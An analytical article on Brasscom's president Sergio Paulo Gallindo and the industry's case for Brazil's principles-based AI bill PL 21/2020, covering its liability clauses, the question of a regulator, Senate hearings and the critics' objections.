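# Sergio Paulo Gallindo, Brasscom and Brazil's principles-based AI bill PL 21/2020

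## Brasscom, Gallindo and Brazil's first AI bills, 2019 to July 2021

In 2014 Sergio Paulo Gallindo, a Brazilian lawyer and engineer, became executive president of Brasscom, the Brazilian trade association of information technology, communications and digital technology companies. Under him, Brasscom took a leading part in the country's first dispute over how to regulate artificial intelligence. The dispute came to centre on PL (*projeto de lei*, bill) 21/2020, a short framework bill that the Chamber of Deputies passed in September 2021. Brasscom wanted a law that set general principles, left each sector's existing regulator to apply them, created no new central AI authority, and required compensation only where somebody was at fault. Critics said nobody could enforce such a law.

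Gallindo came to Brasscom from telecommunications. He ran the Brazilian arm of British Telecom from 2009 to 2014, after senior jobs at the equipment maker Nortel and the operator GVT, according to the biographical note in his *Formação Educacional e Empregabilidade em TIC* (2019). He has first degrees in electronic engineering and law, and master's degrees in computer science and law. In 2021 he drew on this background, using telecoms as his example of an industry that needs a regulator and arguing in the vocabulary of economic law. Nearshore Americas' *Sergio Paulo Gallindo to Take Over as CEO of Brasscom* called the association an "IT lobby group" and named Antonio Carlos Rego Gil as his predecessor. The date Gallindo left the post is less clear. He still used the title on 14 December 2022, in slides for a Senate hearing on voting machines (Gallindo (2022), in *Audiência Pública*). IT Section's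 *Roberta Piozzi é nomeada diretora de projetos e parcerias em educação* (2024) shows that Affonso Nina was president by October 2024.

Brasscom had 79 corporate groups as members in late 2019 and 87 by April 2022, when Gallindo (2022) presented *Audiência Pública* at another Senate hearing. Its slides class 46 of the groups as Latin American by origin of capital, 25 as North American, 9 as European and 7 as Asian. The members from outside the region included some of the largest technology companies; Nearshore Americas had named IBM, Microsoft and Intel among the members when Gallindo took over. The slides also list members by line of business, where a company can appear under several headings: 62 in ICT services, 47 in software, 20 in artificial intelligence, 15 in social networks or platforms and 7 in telecoms. Many members therefore sold or ran AI systems and would have been subject to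 the duties an AI law created.

The members also decide Brasscom's positions. Specialists from the member companies draft them in working groups, and the members set the association's priorities and choose when it should make representations, according to Brasscom's *ASG do Macrossetor de TICs* (2025). A Brasscom charter is thus a text that companies have agreed on, and it may differ in places from Gallindo's own view. Lobbying was a large part of the association's work. Brasscom's *Relato Integrado ASG* (2022) listed "intense" activity with all three branches of government among the achievements of 2021, along with closer relations with the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority.

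### Three bills in two houses

An ordinary bill in Brazil must pass both houses of Congress. A deputy's bill starts in the Chamber and a senator's in the Senate. In each house, a rapporteur reports on the text and may propose a rewritten version, called a substitute. Under Article 65 of the constitution, the second house reviews a bill passed by the first. If the second house approves the bill, it goes to the president for signature or veto. If it rejects the bill, the bill fails. If it amends the bill, the first house votes on the amendments. PL 21/2020 started in the Chamber, so it would also have to pass the Senate.

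By July 2021, three AI bills were pending. Senator Styvenson Valentim had introduced PL 5051/2019 and Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo had introduced PL 872/2021, both in the Senate. The third, Deputy Eduardo Bismarck's PL 21/2020, was in the Chamber of Deputies under an urgency procedure, which lets a bill reach the floor without waiting for committees to vote. All three were short. Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Catholic University of São Paulo who studies the social effects of AI, said in a Senate debate that month that PL 21/2020 had seven pages and PL 872/2021 had four, while the regulation the European Commission had proposed in April had 108 (Senado Federal, *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos*, 2021). She found the two Brazilian bills very similar and both too general.

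### The legal terms

Brazilian lawyers call such a text *principiológica*, or principles-based, because it states aims and general standards and leaves detailed duties to later rules. For example, it might require a bank's credit-scoring system to be understandable without specifying what the bank must tell a rejected applicant. The advantage is that the text does not become outdated as the technology changes. The labour judge Oscar Krost described the drawback in *Projeto de Lei no 21/2020 e a Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, after reading Bismarck's original bill article by article. Under the constitution, only a law can oblige anyone to act, and Krost thought a text this abstract might end up as a mere recommendation. He asked what "respect for democratic values" would require in a real case and advised that detailed rules should follow.

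Regulation can also differ in timing. Ex ante rules set duties before any harm occurs, as when a telephone company needs a licence and must meet coverage targets. Ex post intervention follows a harm or market failure, as when a competition authority fines a company for shutting out its rivals.

The last distinction is between fault-based and strict liability. Under fault-based liability, a defendant pays compensation only for acting negligently or intentionally, so a driver who hits a cyclist pays if he was careless. Under strict liability, the defendant pays regardless of fault, so a company that makes a defective kettle pays for a burn even if the company took every reasonable care. Brazilian law already holds manufacturers strictly liable to consumers and employers strictly liable for the risks of their business, as Krost noted. For AI, the choice matters most when a system has clearly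 injured someone but no one can identify a careless step in building or running it, because under a fault rule the injured person bears the loss.

### The charters of 2019 and 2020

Brasscom (2019) set out its first position in a two-page charter of principles and recommendations that November. The association called broad regulation of AI "premature" and proposed guiding principles instead, endorsing those the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted a few months earlier. The charter lists six principles. AI systems should benefit society as a whole, respect the law and fundamental rights, be understandable, and protect data and security. Developers should observe the principles from the design stage on, and development should follow good practice worldwide.

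Most of these sentences have "AI systems" as their subject, which leaves unclear who must do what. Only the principle on responsible development and use explicitly places an obligation on the industry. Companies have "the responsibility" to recognise potential misuses of the technology, and "the responsibility and opportunity" to take measures against conduct that is reasonably foreseeable and contrary to the principles. This standard is close to the one a court would apply in a negligence case, but the provider decides which misuses are foreseeable and which measures are enough. Brasscom proposed no audits, record-keeping, outside checks or penalties. Providers had even more discretion over transparency, since systems were to be understandable "subject to" industrial and business secrets and intellectual property. A lender, for example, could decide what to withhold as secret from a person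 refused a loan.

The second half of the charter was addressed to the state, and its requests were more concrete. Brasscom asked government to encourage AI adoption, open its databases in machine-readable form, fund research and development, teach the relevant skills from basic schooling onwards, and train workers.

On 14 March 2020, a month after Bismarck's bill went before a Chamber committee, Brasscom issued a new version jointly with ABEP-TIC, the association of the Brazilian states' information technology bodies. Brasscom's *Carta de Princípios para Inteligência Artificial* (2020) keeps the six principles nearly word for word, but makes two cuts that bring its wording closer to the critics' position. It drops the sentence calling broad regulation premature. It also drops the proviso about trade secrets, so the transparency principle is now one short requirement that AI systems be understandable.

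A new item on "maturity" in the 2020 charter withdraws much of this. The two associations wrote that exploration and development of the technology, dialogue among all interested parties, and basic principles built by consensus should come before "any" regulatory initiative. Brasscom had objected only to broad regulation in 2019, but this condition covered narrow rules as well. The signatories did not say how to judge whether the technology was mature enough, and requiring consensus gives each party, including industry, something close to a veto. Organisations wrote both charters, and neither quotes Gallindo. His own reasoning is easier to follow in what he told the Senate in 2021.

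### The Senate debate of 16 July 2021

The debate was about PL 872/2021. Senators had proposed 17 amendments to the bill on 26 May, on matters including jobs, fake news, traceability and liability for automated decisions, and the Senate called in experts before going further. Twelve guests had five minutes each. Four spoke for industry associations and most of the others for ministries or public bodies; none represented a trade union, consumer group or civil rights organisation. Gallindo spoke about the Senate's initiative and AI law in general, but did not discuss PL 21/2020.

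He began by giving his own definition of AI as a branch of computer science that tries to build systems able to perform tasks like those humans perform. These systems, he said, rely on algorithms, heavy computation and abundant data. He wanted partly to remove the technology's "aura", and said that a neural network has nothing to do with biology and is really a large mathematical graph. He still called AI disruptive for the whole economy, and concluded that legislating on it required special caution.

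Gallindo then argued from economic law that states regulate where there are monopolies or essential facilities, meaning infrastructure that competitors need and cannot easily duplicate. He gave telecoms as an example and credited the General Telecommunications Law with much of the progress of Brazil's network. For other technologies, he said, most countries that lead in technology intervene after the fact, without prescribing how to build a technology or trying to foresee its effects, and meanwhile promote development through incentives.

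The argument is coherent, but it depends on what regulation is for. Essential facilities call for ex ante rules because a monopolist can overcharge or exclude, and AI in 2021 had many competing suppliers. The bills' supporters, though, were not worried about market power. Earlier that morning Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior, the head of the ANPD, had mentioned hiring decisions and the identification of criminal suspects. A wrong identification causes harm in a competitive market as well as in a monopoly, and a remedy may come too late for the person arrested.

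Gallindo then outlined a future law for the Senate, with fundamental principles, stated aims, a precise vocabulary, a commitment to AI as a long-term state policy, international cooperation, and limits on the use of AI by public authorities. He said the law should establish when there is damage and require whoever caused it to repair it. It should also reward good practices and corporate governance, as Brazil's 2018 general data protection law, the LGPD, already did. He wanted its main purpose to be funding the adoption and development of AI and the training of talent. Finally, he suggested an advisory council drawn from several sectors to keep the law "alive". He did not propose giving the council power to issue rules or punish violations.

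Gallindo cited figures to show that the state was investing too little. According to the debate transcript, he forecast R$115 billion of AI investment in Brazil over four years, with public investment at 1.3% of the private amount. The R$115 billion is almost certainly a slip, because his 2022 slides give R$11.5 billion for 2021 to 2024 and R$150.5 million in public initiatives over five years, which is 1.3%. The ratio is still rough. About half of the R$150.5 million was to come from companies taking part in the programmes, so the public share was smaller. But the slides may also count too little for AI research centres. They include only R$20 million over ten years for up to eight centres, while Marcio Migon, coordinator of Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, said in the same debate that nearly R$80 million could go to eight such centres in that time.

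Gallindo went further in the questions after his speech. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, asked what to expect from a law aimed at a single technology. Gallindo replied that there was no precedent of advanced countries regulating technology, and that the right course "presupposes trust in economic agents". He said that many of AI's problems were problems of statistics and models, and that companies were correcting them because they value ethics. He was right to the extent that no major economy had yet enacted a general AI law, but the European Commission had proposed one, as Gomes had mentioned in his question. Gallindo offered no way to check whether a company had corrected its model.

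Gallindo accepted that liability could be debated, but added that the Civil Code already provided for the repair of damage. This left open whether liability for AI should depend on fault, because the Code generally requires fault but imposes strict liability for activities that by their nature create risk for others. Gallindo did not say in July 2021 which rule he wanted for AI, but he took a position in 2022.

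Gallindo was firmest about limiting the state's use of AI. When a member of the public asked how to keep AI from creating continuous surveillance of individuals, he answered that the law should contain safeguards and limits on surveillance by public authorities. He accepted that cameras can help fight crime, but wanted mechanisms to prevent abuse of the data they collect. His outline had already called for limits on public authorities' use of AI, but included none for companies.

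Two officials who had spoken just before him started from similar premises but reached different conclusions. Ortunho, the head of the ANPD, also favoured principles that left room for future technologies and rules proportionate to risk. But he said a law would also need a "regulatory or supervisory body", because no statute could settle every aspect of AI in detail and somebody had to ensure compliance. He therefore saw the generality that industry valued in a principles-based law as a reason to have a regulator. Fabricio da Mota Alves, who represented the Senate on the national data protection council, welcomed the two Senate bills as the start of a discussion but said that principles were not enough. He said companies would have to document what their systems did, because otherwise no one could check compliance later, and the law would need supervision and penalties. He thought the ANPD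 might take on that role.

Gallindo did not address the question of a regulator in his five minutes. Igor Luna, of the digital commerce association camara-e.net, argued for relying on the existing agencies, saying that no body was better placed to regulate AI in civil aviation than the aviation agency, or in medicine than the health agencies. Loren Spíndola, of the software association ABES, added that AI also uses weather, farm and industrial data, which lie outside the ANPD's remit. Both points count against giving everything to the ANPD, but they are weaker arguments against a law that names no supervisor. Kaufman made that complaint about PL 872/2021 in the Senado Federal debate, saying that the bill provided no fines and did not specify whether one central body or one for each sector would supervise AI.

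There was far more agreement on timing. Kaufman warned against passing a law that year, and Senator Izalci Lucas, who chaired the parliamentary front for science and technology, thought even the following year might be too soon. The Chamber was moving faster, however, and was considering PL 21/2020 under an urgency procedure.

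## The bill passed in September 2021, its industry defence and its critics

The Chamber's rapporteur for PL 21/2020, Deputy Luísa Canziani, presented a rewritten text on 28 September 2021, and the deputies voted on it the next day. Her version was shorter than Bismarck's original and left more to later rules.

### What Canziani changed

Before the vote, Data Privacy Brasil, a data protection school and research association, had reprinted Bismarck's articles with comments. Salomão, Leme and colleagues, in *Nota Técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei 21/2020*, had outlined all 16 of them for a research centre at the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV). The official text of the Câmara dos Deputados has ten articles, and the main differences are these:

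| | Bismarck's original | Canziani substitute as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Defined terms | Six, including "AI agents", "stakeholders" and "impact report" | One, "AI system" |
| Rights of affected people | Separate articles (7 and 8) | A right to information, within the principle of transparency |
| Duties of developers and operators | A list (article 9) | No list; some duties appear within the principles |
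| Discriminatory use | "Impossibility" of such use | "Mitigation of the possibility" of such use |
| Impact reports | Public authorities could ask for publication | None |
| Labour rights | Named among the foundations and principles | Not named |

Under the new wording on discrimination, a company could reduce the risk of discriminatory use, discriminate anyway, and still claim to have followed the principle, although discrimination itself remained illegal under other laws. The bill also dropped the impact reports, a means of outside control. Federal, state and municipal authorities could have requested these reports, which would have described a system's life cycle and the measures taken against its risks. The law firm TozziniFreire pointed out the omission a week after the vote in *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian "Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2021).

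### The text as passed

Article 2 defines an AI system as one that processes data to pursue goals set by humans, can learn to perceive, interpret and interact with its surroundings, and makes predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. Its non-exhaustive list of techniques covers machine learning, systems based on knowledge or logic, and statistical methods. The law would not apply to automation that only follows predefined parameters and cannot learn. It would therefore cover a credit model trained on past borrowers but not a payroll program with fixed tax rates.

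The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the list, because many logic-based systems do not learn. A system that rejects benefits applicants through a long chain of fixed rules could do as much harm as one that learns, yet fall outside the law. Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues nevertheless thought the exclusion was correct in *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (2022). Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022), a network of 51 civil society and academic organisations, found the "learn to perceive" test too vague. Academic contributors to a Senate consultation that year generally considered the definition too narrow, according to the Senado Federal's summary.

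Article 4 lists 15 foundations for AI in Brazil, including innovation, free enterprise, human rights and data protection. Another is encouraging self-regulation through codes of conduct and guides to good practice. In the English translation, the Chamber of Deputies' *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020), these codes "may serve as indicative elements of compliance". A company in a dispute could so cite its trade association's code in its favour, though "may" and "indicative" leave a court or agency free to disagree. The article does not set minimum content for a code or require anyone to approve it.

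Article 5 contains eight principles:

- **Beneficial purpose:** AI systems should seek good results for humanity.
- **Human centrality:** systems should respect dignity, privacy and fundamental rights.
- **Non-discrimination:** the possibility of discriminatory, illegal or abusive use should be reduced.
- **Neutrality:** developers and operators receive a "recommendation" to identify and reduce unlawful bias.
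- **Transparency:** people have a right to know when they are communicating with an AI system, who operates it and, where fundamental rights face a relevant risk, the general criteria it follows. Trade secrets limit this right.
- **Security and prevention:** risk measures should be reasonable, available at the time and economically feasible.
- **Responsible innovation:** developers and operators document their internal management and answer for a system's results, within the limits of their participation.
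- **Data availability:** training on copyrighted texts and databases does not infringe copyright if it leaves the owner's normal exploitation of the work unaffected.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede criticised the bill but wanted Congress to keep its copyright clause and extend it to other works, such as images, because licensing every item in a large training set could make research impossible.

Articles 6 and 8 are mainly addressed to the state. Under article 6, public authorities may make specific rules for AI only when "absolutely necessary" to guarantee compliance with existing law. Read literally, this would let an agency make a rule to help enforce an existing protection, but not to create a new one. The competent body in each sector would act, and its intervention would have to be proportionate to a system's concrete risks and their probability. It would have to compare those risks with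 the system's potential social and economic benefits and with the risks of similar systems that do not use AI. It would also need evidence, a public consultation and a regulatory impact analysis before adopting a rule.

If an authority finds high risk in a particular case, it may request information about security measures, though trade secrets are again protected. The bill sets no consequence for refusing.

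Article 8 gives the sector bodies broader powers. Under regulations from the federal executive, they must monitor how companies manage AI risks, recognise self-regulatory institutions, and "establish rights, duties, and responsibilities". The last power is hard to reconcile with article 6. A health agency might cite article 8 to impose testing duties, while a manufacturer would reply that existing law did not make them absolutely necessary. Article 9 reserves legislation on AI to the federal level, so a state could not fill the gap with its own AI law.

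The bill contains no fines or other penalties of its own, does not create or name a regulator, and does not prohibit any particular use of AI. It only lists protection against abusive market practices as a foundation and refers to the existing competition law, although The Rio Times reported that it would forbid using AI for such practices.

### The liability clauses

Article 6, item VI sets a guideline for rules on the liability of those who develop and operate AI. Unless another law provides otherwise, these rules "shall be based on subjective liability", the Brazilian term for fault-based liability. They must also take into account each party's actual participation, the specific damage the rules aim to prevent or repair, and how a party can demonstrate compliance through "reasonable efforts consistent with international standards and best market practices".

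Under paragraph 3, which covers consumer relations, the responsible party must repair damage "regardless of guilt" (strict liability), but only "within the limit of their effective participation in the harmful event". The paragraph refers to the Consumer Protection Code, under which several parties who caused the same damage can each owe the consumer the full amount. Limiting each party to its own share could leave a consumer worse off than under the Code, and the bill does not specify how to reconcile the two.

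Paragraph 4 repeats, almost word for word, the constitution's strict liability rule for the state. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, are liable for damage their agents cause to others while acting in that role. They can recover the compensation they pay from the agent responsible if the agent acted intentionally or negligently.

The liability rule depends on who suffers the damage. A bank customer harmed by a credit model could rely on paragraph 3, and a patient in a public hospital could rely on paragraph 4. A farming company that loses a harvest to faulty irrigation software would usually have to prove fault. Silva and colleagues called the scheme inconsistent because it refers to several existing laws without settling which is the default.

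### The vote of 29 September

The Chamber approved the substitute by 413 to 15, TozziniFreire reported. Canziani told the deputies that she had taken risk-based management from the European Union and the concept of AI from the OECD, and that failing to approve the bill that day would inhibit investment, according to Congresso em Foco. The Rio Times reported that she also called the technology dynamic and constantly evolving, which is the usual reason for preferring principles to detailed rules. Her comparison with the European Union was only partly right, because the European Commission's proposal graded systems by risk but also banned some practices and set fines of up to €30 million or 6% of a company's global turnover.

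The opposition Workers' Party (PT) had tried to postpone the debate. Its deputy Leo de Brito called for adjustments to the text, then withdrew the party's delaying motions and supported the bill, according to the official summary of the session (Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (2021)). The left-wing PSOL was the only party to vote against it. Speaking for PSOL, Talíria Petrone objected that there had been too little discussion and too few public hearings.

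The PT then lost votes on two amendments. One would have required an impact study, open to the public, before high-risk AI was developed. Congresso em Foco described the other as user participation to prevent discrimination by AI programs, while TozziniFreire described it as diversity measures in the public administration. The first vote shows that the omission of impact reports was deliberate, since the deputies could have restored a form of them and refused.

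After the vote, Bismarck thanked the federal judge Caroline Tauk. In the FGV note, which she co-wrote, Tauk had argued that the urgency procedure was incompatible with the public debate the subject needed, and had asked for penalties. The bill went to the Senate, where a later report recommended declaring it moot and approving PL 2338/2023 instead (Senado Federal).

### The manifesto that Brasscom signed

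Fifteen organisations, including Brasscom, backed the substitute in ABES's *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial*. Most represented technology companies, but others represented credit bureaus and shopkeepers, which use AI as customers. The manifesto is a joint text that does not mention Gallindo, so it shows what Brasscom was willing to sign, but not Gallindo's own reasoning.

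The signatories wanted an "inaugural" law of principles that agencies or Congress could supplement later. They accepted that a more detailed debate was still to come, but said it would require observing concrete uses in each sector. They wrote that Brazilian society was ready for such a law, citing the year's public hearings and several years of debate. Brasscom's position had shifted somewhat since March 2020, when its second charter put the technology's maturity ahead of any regulatory initiative.

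They also repeated ABES's point from the Senate in July that AI is a much wider subject than data protection. They concluded from this that the law should encourage good practice "without prior bans" and leave technical questions to sector regulators. This conclusion needs more support, because the fact that much AI uses no personal data has little bearing on whether Congress should ban, say, facial recognition by police in public spaces.

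On enforcement, the signatories argued that Brazil needed neither a new authority nor special sanctions, because it already had a robust institutional system for protecting individual rights and AI was subject to all of it. They added that public money was scarce and that the bill used existing bodies.

### The criticism that the bill was too light

The critics wrote about two versions of the bill. Both Data Privacy Brasil and Salomão and colleagues wrote about Bismarck's original in about August 2021. Coalizão Direitos na Rede and Silva and colleagues, from the internet research institute IRIS, wrote in 2022 about the text the Chamber had passed. IRIS and the research arm of Data Privacy Brasil belong to the coalition, so the agreement among these three groups is less independent than it looks.

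Data Privacy Brasil argued that the original bill relied too much on principles and had too little binding content. Without supervision or a means of compulsion, it said, principles could not achieve the bill's own purpose of regulating AI. But it also wrote that strict lists of permitted and forbidden practices had failed in the past, and that principles could guide developers until institutions were mature enough to set specific duties. This view was close to the manifesto's. Unlike industry, however, Data Privacy Brasil wanted some binding duties at once, including mandatory impact reports for high-risk systems, and a council of government, business, civil society and academics to work alongside the sector regulators.

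Salomão and colleagues read the same articles as more binding, arguing that Bismarck's bill imposed real duties on companies and public bodies. They criticised it for neither allocating responsibility clearly nor setting penalties for non-compliance. They were open to the sector approach and wanted specific rules for particular fields to follow the general law, citing the National Council of Justice's 2020 resolution on AI in the courts as an example.

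The Canziani substitute strengthened this objection because the bill now lacked the list of duties as well as penalties. Coalizão Direitos na Rede argued that supervision presupposes obligations and sanctions, so any regulator created under the passed text would have nothing to do. This slightly overstates the problem, since the duty to document internal management and the right to information are obligations of a kind, and article 8 would let sector bodies add more. But an agency could punish violations only under powers it already had from other laws, and some agencies have much stronger powers than others.

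Industry argued that existing law made up for the bill's lack of penalties. The argument has some force, because the LGPD, consumer law and competition law carry sanctions and apply to a company whether or not it uses AI. Even the coalition doubted whether Brazil should keep creating a new authority for each new technology, although it also asked whether a law without an independent supervisor would exist only on paper. But existing authorities can enforce only duties that the law already imposes, so they could not fine a developer for failing to test a system for bias unless a law required the test.

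Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a critic of the passed text, also called for bans on facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing, autonomous weapons, emotion recognition and social scoring. ABES and the other signatories preferred to let sector regulators judge each use in context. This approach is weak for police surveillance, because the public body closest to the use often wants the technology. Gallindo had told the Senate in July that the law should limit surveillance by public authorities, but the bill his association endorsed in September sets no specific limit on it.

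Silva and colleagues called the bill a step backwards from the LGPD on transparency. Article 20 of that law lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, along with clear information about the criteria. The bill has no right to review, but it would not have repealed the LGPD, and its article 4 calls for harmony with that law, so the existing right would probably have survived. Their criticism is stronger on what the bill failed to add, such as human review. They also wanted impact reports, which Brazil already uses in environmental and data protection law. The manifesto does not discuss such reports and relies on incentives for good governance.

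### Two test cases

How well the sector model works depends on what the AI is used for. Suppose a hospital buys software that reads chest X-rays and puts urgent cases first. The software often overlooks pneumonia in children because its developer trained it mostly on images of adults. The obvious supervisor is Anvisa, the federal health surveillance agency, which already decides which medical devices companies may sell in Brazil. Under article 8, Anvisa could monitor the developer's risk management and require tests on images of children. If the developer refused, Anvisa could use its powers under health law.

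Article 6's comparison with systems that do not use AI would also be useful. If the software missed 4 in 100 cases of pneumonia and radiologists missed 7, a strict rule might cause deaths by keeping the software out of hospitals. The software could still perform far worse on children than on average, and Anvisa has the medical expertise to ask for figures by age group. A general AI authority would have to acquire or borrow that expertise.

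A retail chain might buy software that ranks job applications and moves women down the list because it was trained on the chain's past hires, most of whom were men. Recruitment has no regulator equivalent to Anvisa. Labour inspectors deal with working conditions and labour law, labour prosecutors can sue over discrimination, and the ANPD supervises the use of personal data. Article 8 would allow the federal executive to make one of them responsible for overseeing such software, but the bill does not name any of them or set a deadline.

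A rejected applicant could still rely on general law. The constitution forbids different hiring criteria on grounds of sex, age or colour, and Law 9.029 of 1995 prohibits discriminatory practices in access to employment. If the software disadvantaged Black applicants, the 1989 law on crimes of racial prejudice might also apply, though a criminal case would normally require intent. The LGPD includes non-discrimination among its principles, and its article 20 gives her the right to request a review of decisions made "solely" by automated means. The chain could argue that this right does not apply because a recruiter approved the final list. Silva and colleagues cited a warning from the organisation Transparência Brasil that, on a literal reading, people could almost never use the right.

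Compensation would be harder to get than in the hospital case. The applicant bought nothing, so she may not count as a consumer under paragraph 3, and paragraph 4 does not cover private retailers. Unless another law imposed stricter liability, she would have to show fault, possibly by a software company she had never heard of.

A woman rejected by discriminatory recruitment software would have the most difficulty finding out that it discriminated. If 200 of 1,000 men reach an interview and only 120 of 1,000 women do, anyone with all the results can see the gap, but each rejected woman sees only her own result. The bill's right to information would give her at most the operator's identity and the general criteria, excluding trade secrets. Courts and labour prosecutors already punish discrimination, with or without AI, as industry could fairly point out, but they can act only once someone has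 noticed it. The impact study that the Chamber voted down might have revealed the gap before the employer used the software. Congress could have addressed this without a central regulator by naming an existing body to oversee recruitment software and requiring employers to test it.

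## Regulator and liability: Brasscom before the Senate's jurists in 2022

In 2022 the Senate set up a commission of jurists to draft a single text that could replace PL 21/2020 and the Senate's own two AI bills, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) of 13 May, the last day of the commission's public hearings. The commission held twelve panels and received 102 written submissions. Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa* (2022), a draft summary of the submissions, reports that most private-sector authors praised a principles-based law, several civil society groups and academics criticised it, and individuals were divided.

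One of the jurists, Fabricio da Mota Alves, had told the Senate in July 2021 that principles were not enough. Another, Bruno Bioni, was a director of Data Privacy Brasil, which had criticised Bismarck's original bill for having too little binding content. Brasscom therefore faced a more sceptical audience than it had in the Chamber.

### Gallindo's testimony of 29 April

Gallindo had fifteen minutes, three times as long as in July 2021, and this time he discussed PL 21/2020. In his slides, he called the bill "meritorious" because it contained principles, rules on use, a vocabulary, rights and some duties. According to the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) of 29 April, he told the jurists that Brasscom had been very active on the bill and considered it a good one, but that the commission could improve it.

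He wanted the law to state that AI is software, as the European Commission's proposal did. Brazil had gone through disputes over the double taxation of software and over copyright, and he thought a clear legal category would spare AI companies the same uncertainty. He also wanted the law to describe AI by its techniques. He said he had always preferred laws to stay out of technological matters, but that AI seemed to be an exception. This departed from the case for a principles-based law, because a list of techniques is the kind of detail that becomes outdated.

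Gallindo also repeated his call for limits on the state's use of AI and said that PL 21/2020, which Brasscom had backed, did not address them. He still did not name any use the law should forbid.

Gallindo compared two foreign models of supervision. The European proposal was centralised and listed high-risk activities in advance. He found it reasonable to single out grave activities, but not to fix high and low risk rigidly while the technology was still developing. In a 2019 executive order, the United States had instead asked its existing agencies to deal with AI. Gallindo thought Brazil could draw on both models. He argued that it already had centralisation, because the constitution reserves legislation on informatics to the federal level, and that it had specialised agencies such as Anvisa, which he thought better able to assess AI in health than any other part of government. But the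 constitutional rule centralises only lawmaking and does not give any federal body the task of checking AI systems in fields without an agency.

He repeated that advanced countries regulate late to encourage innovation, and that regulation should be "surgical" and, as far as possible, ex post. But his slides gave broader grounds for ex ante rules than his 2021 speech, which had relied on monopolies and essential facilities. The grounds now included protection of the citizen as a consumer, systemic risk, essential economic activities and specialised professions. A lawmaker could use these to justify ex ante rules for AI in medicine or banking even if many suppliers competed.

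Gallindo returned to the idea of an advisory council to coordinate the agencies. It would be modelled on Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, in which government, business, academics and civil society take part. The council would monitor and promote AI, issue opinions and coordinate strategic projects, and he presented it as the affordable option.

### Which systems the law would cover

On 10 June Brasscom sent the commission a longer statement, with a cover letter signed by Gallindo. Brasscom's *Considerações sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2022) proposed that the law apply only to high-risk systems and that companies decide for themselves which of their systems qualified. The law would set general criteria but not list high-risk activities, because a system's risk depends on where and how someone uses it.

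A company would begin with a short screening. If the system might be high-risk, the company would carry out an impact assessment covering the severity and likelihood of harm, the degree of human involvement, the expected benefits, the drawbacks of not using AI, and the measures taken to reduce risk. It would then assess the remaining risk and, if that was low, could treat the system as outside the law.

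Brasscom accepted that the law could make these assessments compulsory for potentially high-risk systems, which went further than PL 21/2020, a bill with no provision for impact reports. But the companies would assess themselves, and Brasscom did not propose that they publish the results or send them to an authority. Certification by an independent body would be optional. A retailer could conclude that it had removed the bias from its recruitment software and that the law no longer applied, and a rejected applicant would have no assessment to challenge.

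The association had a reasonable argument against treating all AI alike. Software that analyses weather data or finds defects on a factory floor seldom threatens anyone's privacy, and requiring the same paperwork for it as for riskier systems would be wasteful. The association's list of low-risk uses is less convincing because it includes the detection of fraud and money laundering, where a false alarm can leave a customer without access to a bank account.

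Brasscom also wanted systems that posed an "unacceptable" risk to be banned only if a concrete analysis showed that the expected benefits did not offset or reduce the risks. Human review of automated decisions would be an exception for high-risk cases, and the reviewer would explain the decision rather than make a new one. The transparency principle in the charter of principles, as quoted in the June paper, lets the provider choose the appropriate measures, a discretion that the 2020 version did not spell out.

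### Who would apply the sanctions

For systems covered by the law, Brasscom recommended responsive regulation, which arranges the means of control in a pyramid. Self-regulation at the base covers most situations, and intrusive state action at the top, including fines, is kept for cases that strictly require it. At the hearing of 13 May, Paloma Mendes, a professor at the Catholic University of Pernambuco, explained that a company that follows the rules stays at the base, while one that repeatedly breaks them faces heavier measures. For example, an electricity company whose software wrongly disconnects customers might first get a chance to fix the problem under its own code of conduct, then receive a warning, and finally a fine.

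Brasscom presented the model as a middle way between regulation and deregulation. Most situations would fall under self-regulation, so the statute would need fewer detailed rules and would become outdated more slowly. Brasscom pointed out that Anatel, the telecoms agency, and ANEEL, the electricity agency, already used the approach. However, both agencies have legal powers over the companies they supervise, so both sectors already have a regulator at the top of the pyramid.

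Brasscom opposed a central AI regulator and wanted each sector's regulator to deal with uses in its own field. It did not say who would punish a company in a field without a regulator. Crisleine Yamaji of the banking federation Febraban had raised this problem just before Gallindo's panel speech in April, saying that most economic agents in Brazil are not regulated. She also worried that uneven supervision would put banks at a disadvantage against newer financial firms.

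Brasscom wanted government, business and civil society to have equal representation on the advisory council, and proposed that the council promote studies, make recommendations, propose research programmes and take part in technical forums. None of these powers would let it order a company to do anything. On 13 May, Clara Iglesias Keller, one of the jurists, told the speakers that Brazilian councils traditionally advise on policy without binding anyone, and asked how useful one would be if the commission wanted regulation with "teeth".

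Industry speakers gave two answers that day. Rony Vainzof, of the commerce federation FecomercioSP, said that the sector bodies should use the sanctions they already had and that the courts would handle compensation. He accepted that the original bill lacked minimum guarantees of governance. Andriei Gutierrez, of the digital commerce association camara-e.net, conceded more, agreeing that separate regulators might set rules that were too lax where industry had strong influence and too strict elsewhere. He suggested that a committee of agencies and ministries define risk categories and perhaps discuss how to calculate penalties, while the agencies applied the rules.

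Gutierrez's committee would make supervision more consistent, but it would still need an agency in each field to carry out its decisions. Estela Aranha, another of the jurists, asked how the model would protect rights in unregulated sectors or keep an unsafe product off the market. A regulator that starts with persuasion and moves up the pyramid after repeated violations may act too late to protect the first people harmed.

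Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil objected to how industry used the theory of responsive regulation. He said it had always included the capacity to punish and had never meant deregulation. He added that it depends on outside groups that can pressure companies and regulators, and that Brazilian civil society and universities often lack the money to do so. Mendes, who favoured the model, wanted an independent regulator to run it in partnership with the existing agencies.

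The critics did not agree on an alternative. Raquel Saraiva, of the Recife research institute IP.rec, did not want a new authority because she thought the courts could deal with violations and a council with balanced membership could guide policy. Fernando Filgueiras, a political scientist, supported industry's preference for existing agencies. He said regulating AI as such was like regulating the screwdriver used to build a car. His comparison supports using sector expertise where it exists, but fields such as recruitment have no specialist regulator.

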